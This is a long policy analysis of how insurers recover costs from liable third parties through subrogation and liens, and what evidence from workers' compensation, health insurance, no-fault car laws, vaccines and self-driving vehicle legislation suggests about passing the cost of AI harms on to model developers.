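Workers' compensation pays for an injured employee's medical care and part of their lost wages, regardless of who was at fault. In return, the employee generally cannot sue the employer, but can still sue anyone else who contributed to the injury, such as the maker of a machine that injured them. An employee who wins must repay the compensation insurer out of the proceeds, as a plaintiffs' lawyer explains on the blog Litigation and Trial. Lawyers call the insurer's right to that money a lien.

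So the injured person usually brings the suit, and the insurer waits for its share, which varies greatly between states. Deloitte's *Ohio Bureau of Workers’ Compensation Comprehensive Study* (2009), a review of the state fund that insures most Ohio employers, compares the rules in nine states.

Suppose a press crushes an employee's hand. The total loss is $200,000, of which the compensation insurer has paid $60,000. The employee settles with the maker of the press for $120,000, and $40,000 of that goes on legal fees and expenses, which leaves $80,000. Ohio divides the remainder in proportion to each side's loss:

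insurer's share = benefits ÷ (benefits + uncompensated loss) × net recovery = 60,000 ÷ 200,000 × 80,000 = $24,000

The employee keeps $56,000. Washington State gives the employee 25% of the remainder, or $20,000, and the insurer takes the rest until it has recovered all the benefits it has paid. In this case it gets the full $60,000.

The insurer recovers 40% of its payments in Ohio and 100% in Washington, but the maker of the press pays $120,000 in both states. A high recovery rate in workers' compensation is therefore poor evidence that manufacturers pay more. The insurer's lien mostly determines how the employee and the insurer divide a settlement that the employee's lawyer has already won. The lien can affect the manufacturer indirectly, since an employee who expects to keep only $20,000 has less reason to sue.

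Some states let the insurer act when the employee does not. In Illinois, the insurer can sue if the employee has not done so three months before the deadline. In Washington, if the employee decides against suing, the claim automatically transfers to the state fund. The fund can then recover non-economic damages such as pain and suffering, which subrogated insurers usually cannot. Rules like these could produce the additional lawsuits that Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts. In Kentucky, by contrast, an insurer that fails to join the employee's case before a settlement loses its right to any of the money.

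### What Ohio's fund collected

Deloitte examined the fund's database of 13,140 claims that staff had referred for possible recovery, covering injuries from 2003 to April 2008. The claims start in 2003 because the Supreme Court of Ohio had found the earlier subrogation statute unconstitutional, and the fund could not resume collecting until the legislature rewrote it that year.

The fund dropped 3,044 of the referred claims, or 23%. It judged 1,743 of these uncollectible and found it had no right to recover in another 945. The review does not report how many of the remaining claims ended in a payment, or how many compensation claims Ohio handled in total, so it does not give a success rate or the share of all compensation claims that led to a recovery. It also does not break down the claims by type of defendant.

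When the fund did settle, it received $7,593 on average. The average time from injury to settlement was 599 days, but this understates the usual delay, because for recent injuries the database could include only cases that settled quickly. For injuries in 2003, the oldest in the sample, the average was 742 days. Each specialist had 400 to 500 open cases, and Deloitte thought this workload made it hard for them to get involved before the employee had negotiated a settlement.

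The fund sends every litigated case, and others of particularly high value, to the state attorney general's office, whose fees averaged $1,799. Deloitte divides this by the average settlement of $7,593 to get 24%. That percentage is probably too high for the cases involved, because the fee seems to be an average over the cases that went to the lawyers, which tend to be larger, while the settlement figure covers settlements in general. But the fund also bears part of the cost of the employee's own lawyer, whose fee comes out of the settlement before it is divided. In Indiana, the insurer's share of that fee is 25% of what it recovers if no one files a suit and a third if someone does.

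Recoveries also lower the employer's premium. If the fund recovers 40% of a claim's cost, it reduces the cost on the employer's record by about 40%, subject to some limits, and the premium falls accordingly. This is how experience rating should work in theory, at least when the defendant was at fault, because the employer pays less for an accident that someone else caused.

### How many workplace injuries lead to a claim against someone else

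An American government task force on product liability looked at claims from mid-1976 to early 1977 and found that at least 10% of them arose from workplace accidents. The legal scholar Michael Krauss adds that workplace injuries may account for up to 40% of the money paid. The blog Litigation and Trial, which quotes Krauss in order to disagree with him, objects that he gives no source for the 40%, so it seems best to ignore that number. The 10% is more solid, but it measures the share of product claims that came from workplaces. The share of workplace injuries that led to product claims could be far smaller.

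The economist W. Kip Viscusi studied the subject more directly in a 1989 article on how product liability and workers' compensation interact, which Polinsky and Shavell cite as an empirical study of subrogation. The article uses closed claims, the files that liability insurers have finished with. In a separate study, *The Determinants of the Disposition of Product Liability Claims and Compensation for Bodily Injury*, Viscusi used more than 10,000 closed claims to examine which ones claimants drop, which settle and which reach a verdict. Closed claims are good for following a claim once somebody has made it, but they have the same problem as the task force's 10%, because they leave out every injured worker who never claimed against a manufacturer.

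Verisk, a data company that runs a large database of insurance claims, looked for compensation and general liability claims that had the same claimant and date of loss. From 2021 to 2025, 0.29% of compensation claims had a matching general liability claim, and 1.99% of general liability claims had a matching compensation claim.

The 0.29% measures overlap between claims. A match means only that the injured person also claimed against some business's general liability policy, and that claim may have failed. The figure can also miss recoveries. When a delivery driver is hurt in a crash that another motorist caused, the money normally comes from a motor policy rather than a general liability policy. Litigation and Trial notes that vehicles kill more workers than falls or falling objects do, so this omission may be large. Even when there is a match, the defendant may not be a manufacturer. In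 Verisk's example, one contractor's carelessness injures another contractor's employee on a building site.

Better figures probably exist. NASP's *2021 Workers' Compensation Subrogation Benchmarking Study* covers a range of performance measures, but the association sells it and has not made the results public.

### Health insurance

The best public source on health insurers is a report for the US Department of Labor. Brien and Panis (2013), in *Trends and Practices in Healthcare Subrogation*, collected what they could from regulators and auditors, and the sources agree fairly well:

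- Six large insurers in Ohio recovered $71.5 million between 2006 and 2009, or 0.26% of the $27.3 billion in claims they incurred.
- Eight health maintenance organisations in Maryland recovered an average of 0.28% of their premiums in 2011.
- Thirteen health plans for federal employees recovered roughly 0.2% of the benefits they paid.

If all private health insurers had recovered 0.2% to 0.3%, the total would have been $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion in 2010. The authors call this extrapolation crude, and some of the underlying data are doubtful. The largest of the Ohio insurers is listed as recovering $10,798,000 in 2009, but the same number appears in its accounts as an estimate of future recoveries.

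Still, the true rate would have to be many times higher to change this conclusion. Brien and Panis also read the annual reports of ten large insurers and of ten companies with large health plans, and only one of the twenty mentioned subrogation recoveries. Insurers have sometimes suggested larger sums. In 2000, when Maryland was considering whether to let these organisations subrogate, two of them estimated that a ban would raise premiums for state workers by 1% to 2%, about four to seven times what the state's insurers later reported recovering.

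The rate is low mainly because most health spending is on illness that nobody else caused. Recoveries of 0.26% of all spending could be a large or small share of the spending on injuries for which someone was liable, but no source gives the amount spent on those injuries.

The way insurers look for claims may also be part of the reason. They generally start with software that searches for suspicious diagnoses, such as injuries, poisoning and diseases of the muscles and bones. They may then ignore anything below a threshold, for example $500, and write to the remaining patients to ask what happened. Only a small fraction of these letters lead to a recovery file. This method works for a broken leg, but less well when a product causes what looks like ordinary illness, such as a heart attack from a medicine, because nothing in the diagnosis suggests that anyone else was involved. A patient who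 delays treatment on a chatbot's advice would be just as hard to spot.

### What happens once a health insurer opens a file

Brien and Panis also report results from a 2010 NASP survey. Only 14 organisations took part, all of them volunteers, including health plans, care providers and specialist firms that recover money for them. The survey is too small and unrepresentative to describe the whole industry, but it is the only one of these sources with a separate category for product liability.

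| Type of accident | Closed files with a recovery | Average recovery in those files | Recovery per dollar pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 62.1% | $3,342 | 37 cents |
| Product liability | 36.0% | $10,461 | 31 cents |
| Medical malpractice | 32.4% | $24,800 | 27 cents |
| Property liability | 27.8% | $3,901 | 28 cents |

In these cases, the insurer paid first and then tried to recover the money. Insurers did better in product liability than one might expect, recovering something in more than a third of the files and nearly as much per dollar pursued as in motor accidents. But they open a file only when they think someone else is probably liable and expect a recovery, so these figures exclude the hopeless cases.

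Legal costs in the survey look too low for insurers to have proved product defects themselves. Health plans and providers litigated about 32 of every 1,000 files, at an average outside legal cost of $2,265 per case. One engineer's report could cost most of that. More likely, insurers got much of their product liability money from settlements that patients' own lawyers had negotiated, as with the lien in workers' compensation. If so, these recoveries are not evidence that insurers bring many lawsuits that victims would not have brought.

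Brien and Panis describe a dispute of this kind that reached the US Supreme Court. A health plan had paid $66,866 for James McCutchen's care after a car crash, and his lawyers recovered $110,000 from several third parties. After a 40% fee and expenses, McCutchen had less than $66,000 left, and the plan demanded its full $66,866. The plan and McCutchen were disputing money that the third parties had already paid.

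The survey allows a rough estimate of the cost per dollar recovered. The plans and providers spent about $72 a file on outside lawyers, averaged over all files. Each full-time employee handled about 549 files a year and brought in about $683,000, or $1,244 a file. Outside lawyers therefore cost about 6 cents per dollar recovered. For the specialist firms, which litigated half as often and paid less per case, they cost less than 2 cents. Staff probably cost more than lawyers, adding about 15 cents per dollar if an employee costs $100,000 a year. These averages cover every type of accident, and product cases are likely to be much more expensive.

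About six of the 14 organisations sometimes or always stopped paying when they learned that someone else might be liable, and waited until they had established who was responsible. Waiting led to a recovery or saving in 49% of closed files, compared with 31% when the insurer paid first. An insurer that wants to recover as much as possible may therefore have a reason to make patients wait, which complicates any proposal that relies on victims' insurers to pay quickly.

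### Public payers, and the makers of drugs and devices

Medicare, the federal programme mostly for people over 65, can pay a bill conditionally when a liable party is not expected to pay promptly, and then has a right to recover the money. For Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, federal law requires the states to pursue liable third parties for its costs. The Supreme Court has limited the states' Medicaid claims to the part of a settlement that represents medical expenses.

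In the NASP survey, 25% of closed Medicare files and 21% of closed Medicaid files produced a recovery, compared with 43% for insured private plans and 46% for plans that employers fund themselves. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that 2003 changes to Medicare's rules would save $9 billion over ten years by making other payers pay first. That forecast does not measure how much Medicare recovers from companies that sell harmful products.

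None of these sources gives a separate figure for drug or device makers, in either private or public insurance. The survey's product liability row combines medicines with every other product, and Brien and Panis do not say how many files it covers. This gap is serious because medicines would have been the most useful comparison. Like an AI model, a medicine comes from one company, reaches millions of people and can cause harm that is hard to distinguish from harm with other causes.

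### What the records add to the formula

| Field | How often insurers recover | Amount | Cost of recovery | Usual defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car collisions, US | About 11% to 27% of payments | About $7,900 claimed per filing in 2025; no figure for the amount recovered | $50 arbitration fee, plus staff time | Another driver's insurer |
| Workers' compensation, Ohio, 2003–2008 | No figure; the fund dropped 23% of referred claims | $7,593 per settlement | Up to 24 cents per dollar in cases sent to the state's lawyers, plus a share of the employee's legal fees | No figure |
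| Workers' compensation, US, 2021–2025 | No figure; 0.29% of claims overlap with a general liability claim | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Health insurance, US, all files | 0.2% to 0.3% of payments; 31% of closed files | $3,809 per successful file | 2 to 6 cents per dollar for outside lawyers, plus staff time | No figure |
| Health insurance, US, product liability files | 36% of closed files; no figure as a share of payments | $10,461 per successful file | No figure | Manufacturers and sellers |
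| Drug and device makers | No figure | No figure | No figure | The manufacturer |

Claims records cannot supply the formula's first factor, the share of harm that is insured and paid, because insurers open a file only when someone claims on a policy.

Claims records do help estimate the chance of success and the share recovered. Health insurers recovered 31.4 cents of each dollar they pursued in product liability files, a figure that combines the two. The assumed values, 0.5 and 0.8, gave 40 cents. Using 31.4 cents instead lowers the pass-through rate from 7.2% to 5.7%, so the assumptions were somewhat too high.

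The main problem with the earlier calculation is its assumption that insurers pursue 30% of their payments. Nothing in the records supports a number that high for manufacturers. Suppose that defective products account for 1% of health spending and that health insurers get a tenth of their recoveries from the companies responsible. Both numbers are invented, but neither is absurd. Insurers would then recover 0.026% of their total spending from those companies, or 2.6 cents for each dollar they spent on the injuries. With 60% of harm insured, the pass-through rate would be about 1.6%. If insurers recovered 31.4 cents of each dollar they pursued, they would be pursuing only about 8% of what they paid for such injuries.

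The motor figure combines the last three factors. If insurers recovered from AI developers at the same 27% rate as from careless drivers, the pass-through rate would be 16%, more than twice the original estimate.

Insurers probably find it harder to recover from manufacturers than from other motor insurers. Two motor insurers can often settle who caused a crash from photographs and a few statements, and the other driver usually has the insurance that state law requires. Motor insurers are also claimants in some disputes and defendants in others, so they all gain from a quick and cheap procedure even if it sometimes gets the answer wrong. A manufacturer has less reason to accept such a procedure because it is nearly always the defendant.

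Proving a defect also requires information that the manufacturer holds. Under the rules of Arbitration Forums, neither side can see most of the evidence the other submits. This matters little in a claim over a dented car door, but to show that a language model was defective, an insurer would need the developer's test results and records of what the model did, and would probably have to go to court to get them.

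Recoveries between motor insurers can hide a manufacturer's responsibility. If faulty brakes cause a crash but the two insurers blame a careless driver, the records show a successful recovery and the carmaker pays nothing.

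## Statistical studies of whether liability costs make firms and drivers safer

Insurers could pass more of the cost of AI harm to developers without making any model safer, if developers treated the payments as a cost of doing business. Economists have studied how drivers, employers and manufacturers respond when they have to pay more, or less, for the harm they cause. The studies below test the broader idea that people and firms take more care when accidents cost them more, but none isolates the effect of subrogation.

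### Traffic deaths after no-fault laws

Sixteen American states adopted no-fault car insurance between 1971 and 1976. Under these laws, a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries no matter who caused the crash, and the driver can sue only if the injury is serious or the medical bills pass a threshold. These laws resemble the AI proposal without the recovery claims. If liability keeps drivers careful, traffic deaths should have risen in these states.

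The first studies reached different conclusions. Elisabeth Landes reported in 1982 that traffic deaths had risen, most in the states with the tightest limits on lawsuits. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reran the analysis and found no such increase. They objected that Landes had not accounted for changes in speed limits, drinking ages and motorcycle helmet laws.

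In *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, Gallo (1984) made a simpler comparison. For each no-fault state, Gallo divided the rate of fatal accidents in the four years before the law by the rate in the four years after it, then did the same for the 34 states that kept ordinary liability. The rate fell in both groups, and the ratios differed by only about 0.7%. But Gallo calculated that the comparison could detect only a difference of about 7% or more.

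Later studies had more years of data, and most found an increase in traffic deaths. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They point out that states generally made insurance compulsory at the same time as they limited lawsuits, so earlier studies had measured the two changes together. To separate them, they compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance and ordinary liability. They estimate that the limits on lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6%, which would mean 2,400 to 3,200 extra deaths a year if every state had such limits.

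Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, addressed the further problem that states that choose no-fault may already differ in ways that affect road deaths. Accounts differ on how much they estimated that no-fault increases road deaths. Ghazal's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Insurance* (2008), gives 13% to 14% under one measure of no-fault and about 7% under another. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, gives 5.5% to 9.9%.

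Ghazal also adds new estimates for Canada and reviews several other studies, including McEwin's on Australia and New Zealand, Devlin's and Gaudry's on Quebec, and Loughran's on the United States.

| Study | Place and period | Estimated effect of no-fault on traffic deaths |
|---|---|---|
| McEwin | Australia and New Zealand, 1970–81 | 16% more |
| Devlin | Quebec and Ontario, 1966–84 | 9.6% more |
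| Gaudry | Quebec, from 1978 | 7% more |
| Cummins and colleagues | US, 1968–94 | Between 5.5% and 14% more, depending on the measure |
| Cohen and Dehejia | US, 1970–98 | 6% more |
| Ghazal | Seven Canadian provinces | 5% more |
| Loughran | US, 1971–76 | No significant effect |
| Gallo | US, 1967–81 | No significant effect |

Part of the disagreement comes from grouping very different laws together. Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, used insurance claims to estimate how many people the thresholds kept from suing. Modest thresholds cut the number of successful claimants by half, and the strictest may have excluded nine-tenths. A study that averages across states with modest and strict thresholds will find a weaker effect than one that looks only at states with strict thresholds.

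Ghazal's Canadian results fit this explanation. Quebec and Manitoba abolished all injury lawsuits, and deaths rose by 6.3%. Saskatchewan still let people with high earnings sue for lost income, and deaths rose by 4.1%. Ontario allowed lawsuits over serious and permanent injuries, and Ghazal found no significant change in deaths. One would expect this pattern if liability matters, but with only four provinces, a single unusual one could produce much of it.

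The length of the study period also matters. Loughran's data end in 1976, soon after most of the laws began. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four years around each law, their estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Drivers may adjust slowly, or the shorter period may give a noisier estimate. A true increase of 6% is about the smallest that Gallo's comparison could detect, so Gallo's result is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

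Strict no-fault laws therefore seem more likely to increase road deaths by around 5% than to have no effect. That is a lot of deaths, but a small response to laws that remove most claims. Drivers have other reasons to avoid crashes, including the risk of dying. A developer's staff face no such risk when a model deletes someone's files, so liability might be a larger share of a developer's motivation to take care.

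### When the careless driver has insurance

Cohen and Dehejia also estimate that traffic deaths rise by 2% for each percentage-point fall in the share of drivers without insurance. Liability cover lowers the cost to drivers of harming someone else. A similar effect could seriously weaken the safety incentive from recovery claims if AI developers insure themselves against those claims.

But the estimate looks too large. If uninsured drivers were about as dangerous as everyone else, 1% of drivers would cause about 1% of deaths, so a 2% rise in total deaths would mean that they caused three times as many once insured. Even if they were twice as dangerous to begin with, buying a policy would have to double the deaths they caused. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's direct test of compulsory insurance, which showed no clear effect on deaths. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that drivers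 who stayed uninsured, now illegally, drove more carefully, which offset the increase in deaths caused by newly insured drivers.

*On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states raised the minimum amount of insurance that drivers must buy. A driver with more cover has less to lose personally from a serious crash. The direction of this relationship is more believable than its size.

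### Workplace deaths and employers' premiums

When a state raises workers' compensation benefits, workers may take less care because an injury costs them less, while employers may spend more on safety because their premiums go up.

Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, tested which response is stronger by combining a 1982 survey of American households with new government data on deaths by occupation. They concluded that the employers' response at least offsets the workers', and estimated that death rates at work would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation.

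That is several times the effect that Cohen and Dehejia found for drivers, but it is a long extrapolation. Every state already had workers' compensation in 1982, so the study could compare only higher and lower benefits. The 20% figure assumes that the same relationship holds down to no benefits at all. States with generous benefits may also have had safer workplaces for other reasons, which one year of data cannot easily rule out.

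Researchers have also studied experience rating. Insurers do not simply charge each firm for last year's losses, because a small firm can have a bad year by chance. They use a weight called credibility. As the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Experience rating* explains, credibility is the weight on the firm's actual losses, and the rest of the weight goes on the losses expected of it:

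losses used for rating = credibility × actual losses + (1 − credibility) × expected losses

If an insurer expects a firm to lose $100,000 and the firm loses $200,000, then at 80% credibility the insurer rates the firm as if it had lost $180,000. At 20% credibility the insurer uses $120,000, so the premium reflects only a fifth of the loss above what the insurer expected.

The research broadly supports experience rating. In *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*, Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012) found moderate evidence from six studies that introducing it is associated with fewer injuries, and moderate evidence from seven that strengthening it is associated with fewer and less severe injuries. California's rating bureau, WCIRB, compared employers that had just become large enough for experience rating with unrated employers of similar size and industry.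 Three years after their first adjustment, the newly rated employers' claim frequency had fallen by 17% more than that of the unrated employers.

An earlier review, *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007), compared insurance with inspections and fines. It found strong evidence that firms reduce injuries after receiving a citation or penalty, but weaker evidence that the mere possibility of one makes other firms safer. If the same is true of liability, a developer may respond more to losing its first recovery claim than to the earlier risk of facing one.

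### Fewer claims or fewer injuries

Most of these results share a weakness. An employer can lower its premium by preventing injuries, but also by discouraging injured workers from claiming, by disputing their claims or by getting them back to work sooner. A study that counts claims cannot easily separate the effect of prevention from the effects of these other methods.

Ontario made experience rating much stronger for all firms in 2004. In *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013) followed 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007. Several types of claim became less common after the change, but they were already declining, so the new rules may not have been the cause. Because the results also varied by claim type and period, the researchers suggested that some firms were managing claims and costs instead of making work safer.

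Nobody knows how often employers suppress claims. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research body, concluded in a 2014 briefing that the evidence was too limited for an estimate, though it cited studies suggesting that employers misreport 3% to 9.5% of the claims they describe as involving no time off work. A later study of British Columbia found a good deal of under-reporting, and *Claim Suppression Review* (2022), published on a labour council's website, cites it as evidence of significant suppression. But employers are not the only cause of under-reporting. In the Institute's *Nature and extent of claim suppression in B.C.'s workers' compensation system* (2021), the most common reasons for not claiming were not knowing about the entitlement or how to apply (40%) and thinking it wasn't worth the time (36%).

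Viscusi and Moore's result is less open to this objection because it concerns deaths, which an employer can hardly hide. Few losses from AI are that visible. A customer may never find out that a chatbot gave bad tax advice. A developer could also reduce recovery claims without improving its model, by deleting logs sooner or settling early on confidential terms.

### Product liability, research and withdrawals

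Manufacturers are the closest match to model developers, but there is the least evidence about them. Viscusi (1991), in *Product and Occupational Liability*, concludes that product liability costs affect the safety of designs and the rate at which companies introduce new products. Viscusi adds that nobody has worked out the best level of safety, so a change in design may not benefit society.

Rose-Ackerman (1994), in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, finds the research on innovation inconclusive. One study cited there, Viscusi and Moore (1993), found that higher liability costs went with more spending on research and development when liability was low or moderate, and with less only when it was very high. The high-liability group consisted of eleven industries, including one that covered asbestos manufacturers and another that covered makers of fireworks and battery acid.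 The study suggests that modest recovery claims would not stop AI developers from innovating, but it doesn't show that they would make models safer, because a research budget can pay for many things besides safety.

Rose-Ackerman also reports figures from medicine that help explain why liability might have little effect. In California hospitals in 1974, at most one in ten patients injured by negligence filed a claim, and 40% of claims led to a payment. So at most about 4% of negligent injuries led to a payment, which is close to the low pass-through rates estimated earlier for AI developers.

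Vaccines are the clearest example of liability changing a market. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court described earlier lawsuits over the DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Plaintiffs filed nine suits between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress moved most such claims into a compensation programme.

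The lawsuits clearly affected vaccine supply, but their effect on safety is harder to see. A whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects already existed, and Japan began using it in 1981. American regulators did not license it for infants until 1996, ten years after Congress acted. Companies had strong reason to want a safer vaccine during the wave of lawsuits, but leaving the market was quicker than developing one and taking it through trials. An AI developer could similarly block legal or medical questions, which would reduce its liability but also remove any benefit people got from the answers.

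A 1994 American law provided a better experiment by ending manufacturers' liability for accidents involving most small planes more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used this age cutoff to compare accidents before and after liability ended. They estimate that the change reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%. Owners retired old planes, flew less at night and filed more flight plans, presumably because they could no longer expect to collect from the manufacturer.

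The law applied to planes that had left the factory at least 18 years earlier. Their makers could do little about the design by then, so the finding does not mean that liability makes manufacturers careless. It shows that making someone else pay can do harm when the user controls much of the risk. A business that gives an AI agent access to its only backups is in a similar position to the pilot. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers can still change it, so it has more control than the maker of an old plane.

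### The "uneasy case" against product liability

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2010), Polinsky and Shavell argue that for many widely sold products, product liability probably costs more than it is worth.

Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability improves safety only if it adds to pressures that already exist. A company whose products hurt people loses customers, and regulators already set standards for many dangerous goods. Polinsky and Shavell cite studies of small aircraft, cars and the DTP vaccine, which did not find that product liability had made these products safer.

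Liability can also make prices reflect risks, so that people buy fewer dangerous products, but legal costs may push prices too high and discourage worthwhile purchases. It compensates victims, but often duplicates their own insurance, an objection Geistfeld also makes. Polinsky and Shavell weigh these limited benefits against legal expenses that average more than a dollar for each dollar that reaches a victim, an overhead similar to Rosenberg and Adediran's figure.

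John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same volume with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They object that a handful of studies cannot support such a strong conclusion. A study may fail to find an effect because it has too little data, as Gallo's comparison of no-fault states illustrates. They also think Polinsky and Shavell overlook a purpose of tort law unrelated to deterrence, which is to let injured people hold whoever wronged them to account.

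Goldberg and Zipursky seem right that the evidence on safety is too thin to justify abolishing product liability. But their accountability argument gives little support to subrogation, because an insurer that sues a developer two years after paying a claim is trying to get its money back, and the victim may not know about the suit. Recovery claims therefore have to be justified mainly by lower premiums and harm prevention, and the evidence is weakest for harm prevention.

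Polinsky and Shavell's argument is also weaker for some AI harms than for the products they discuss. It depends on customers or regulators already pressing the manufacturer to make its product safer, and customers have little reason to do so when the victim is a stranger, such as someone impersonated by another person's AI agent. Unless a regulator steps in, liability may be the only one of these three pressures that protects the stranger.

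### How far a model developer resembles these payers

The evidence here comes from other industries, so applying it to AI developers is an inference. The more convincing results come from settings where losses are frequent, the amount each party pays depends on its own record, and that party can reduce the risk. Large employers meet all three conditions. Drivers meet them less well because most people rarely crash, but insurers have data on millions of crashes and know which kinds of driver have them.

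Frequency is the hardest condition to meet for a developer facing a few large claims. Suppose it expects four large recovery claims a year, and a new safety measure cuts the true rate by 20%, to 3.2. If claims arrive independently, the yearly number will typically vary by about two from chance alone, so nobody could detect the improvement from one year's figures. The expected total would take about 25 years to fall two standard deviations below what the old rate would have produced. With 400 claims a year, the same 20% cut would take about three months to produce a gap that large.

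However, a developer can learn without waiting for lawsuits, by testing a model before release and studying failures that never led to a claim. The expected cost of future claims can justify a safety measure even if the claims data never show that it worked. The frequency of claims matters more to a liability insurer, which has to set a premium and may know much less about the model. Some AI losses will also be small and common, and if insurers pooled those claims, the developer's record would become informative much sooner.

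A developer without liability insurance bears the whole cost of each claim it loses, so its costs follow its own record more closely than those of any experience-rated employer. If the developer is insured, its insurer will see few claims and should give them little weight when setting the premium. If that weight, called credibility, were 20%, a developer with twice the expected losses would be rated as only 20% worse than average. The insurer could instead base the premium on test results and security practices, but then most of the incentive would come from the inspection rather than the recovery claims.

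The difficulty of attributing harm weakens this link further. Rose-Ackerman argues that lawsuits work badly when harm is spread thinly over many people or when nobody can trace it to a single source, and recommends regulation in those cases. Both problems apply to many AI losses. If insurers recover from the wrong company in the supply chain, the developer's record looks better than it should, and a product builder pays for faults it cannot fix.

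The developer comes closest to meeting the last condition, the ability to reduce the risk. It can retrain the model, restrict what it does or make it ask for confirmation before a dangerous step, and one change can protect every customer. But it cannot choose the permissions each customer grants, and it may not know how to prevent some failures at a reasonable cost. The vaccine experience suggests that in those cases it may withdraw a product before it finds a fix.

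However, a single judgment could influence frontier AI developers more than it would a hundred thousand small employers, most of whom would never hear of it. There are only a few frontier developers, so each could plausibly lose a claim and respond as firms do after receiving a penalty, and its competitors would notice.

A rough calculation shows how much the pass-through rate limits the safety effect. If deaths would be 20% higher without workers' compensation, then the program reduces them by about 17%. Suppose that employers bear half the cost of workplace deaths through their premiums, that developers respond to costs as strongly as employers do, and that the response is proportional to the share of costs borne. A 7.2% pass-through rate would then reduce harm from AI by about 2.4%, and a 1.6% rate by about 0.5%. But the response may not be proportional, because a developer may do nothing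 until the rate passes a threshold, as in the earlier example of the $10 million precaution.

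## Statutory schemes that pay victims first and recover from manufacturers

Some laws already provide for the victim to be paid first and then give the payer a claim against the manufacturer. A British law on self-driving cars is the closest to the AI proposal, and an American fund for vaccine injuries has the longest record. Neither scheme seems to have recovered any money from a manufacturer, though for different reasons.

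### Britain's self-driving car law

Section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the law that Goudkamp describes, makes a car's insurer liable if the car causes an accident while driving itself on a public road and someone suffers damage as a result. The insurer must also compensate the person in the driver's seat, who under an ordinary liability policy would have to show that someone else was at fault. The insurer can pay less if the injured person was partly at fault, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*. A policy can also exclude the policyholder's own losses if they altered the software in ways the policy prohibits or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

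The insurer's recovery right is in section 5 of *Automated vehicles*. Once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement fixes what the insurer owes, anyone else who was liable to the victim is "under the same liability" to the insurer. If the insurer recovers more than it owed the victim, it must pay the victim the difference. For example, if it settles with a pedestrian for £80,000 and later recovers £100,000 from the carmaker, it keeps £80,000 and pays the pedestrian the other £20,000. If it recovers only £50,000, it keeps all of it. The insurer is therefore repaid before the victim receives any of the recovery, as Sykes would prefer.

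Unlike the surveying firm's insurer, an insurer that pays a pedestrian inherits no liability cap or waiver of subrogation, because the pedestrian has no contract with the carmaker. But the Act creates no new ground for suing a carmaker. According to Herbert Smith Freehills, the insurer has to rely on existing common law and product liability law, which means proving negligence or a defect. The victim only has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself.

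In the pass-through formula, the Act raises the share of harm that is insured and paid but does little to raise the other three factors. If that share rose from 60% to 95% and the other assumed values stayed the same, the pass-through rate would rise from 7.2% to 11.4%.

### Getting the data from the manufacturer

To prove a defect, the insurer needs to know what the car detected and what its software did in the seconds before the crash. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (2022), public bodies that review the law, considered this in a joint report on automated vehicles. Their proposed civil liability amendments cover data retention, data sharing and insurers' secondary claims under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, Britain's main product liability statute.

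Under the report's approach, insurers agree to pay first and in return get access to crash data and the right to claim, according to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *The Law Commissions' Joint Report Automated Vehicles*. The commissions acknowledged "some underlying tensions between insurers and manufacturers" about disclosure. They wanted the two industries to agree on a protocol, and a regulator to have the power to issue a code of practice if they could not. They also recommended a statutory duty to share data with insurers.

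The company that holds the data is often the one the insurer wants to sue. Likewise, an insurer will often want to sue the AI developer that holds the logs, and the developer usually has no duty to share them.

How long the company must keep the data also matters. The commissions first proposed three years, to match the usual time limit for injury claims, but the people they consulted disagreed about it. Three years may be too short for a recovery claim. Suppose a car injures someone in March 2028. The victim sues in February 2031, just inside the limit, and settles a year later. The insurer's right to claim arises only at settlement, and the insurer then has until February 2034 to sue, two years later. The company could have deleted the data in March 2031, nearly three years before that deadline. A careful insurer would ask for a copy soon after the crash, but only if it knew about the crash.

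The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 put much of the commissions' wider plan into law. It sets up a system for authorising self-driving vehicles, in which a named company is responsible for how each type of vehicle drives. Ministers can make collecting and sharing data a condition of authorisation. Much of the detail depends on later regulations.

The insurer's duty to pay and its right to claim have been in force since April 2021, but for years they applied to no vehicles because the government had not listed any car as self-driving. In 2025 the government planned to have the full 2024 regime in place in the second half of 2027. In late 2026 the recovery right therefore still seems untested, and nobody appears to have reported a claim under it.

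The insurer's right to recover from the manufacturer may also matter less than its drafters expected. If one company builds the driving system, owns a fleet of taxis and buys the insurance for them, crashes raise its own premiums and its insurer has no separate manufacturer to sue.

### Japan keeps the owner liable

Japan reached a similar result without a new liability statute. Under its existing law, whoever operates a car for their own benefit, normally the owner, is liable for injuries unless they prove several things, including that the car had no defect. An owner whose car crashes because of faulty software is therefore liable, and the owner's compulsory insurance pays the victim.

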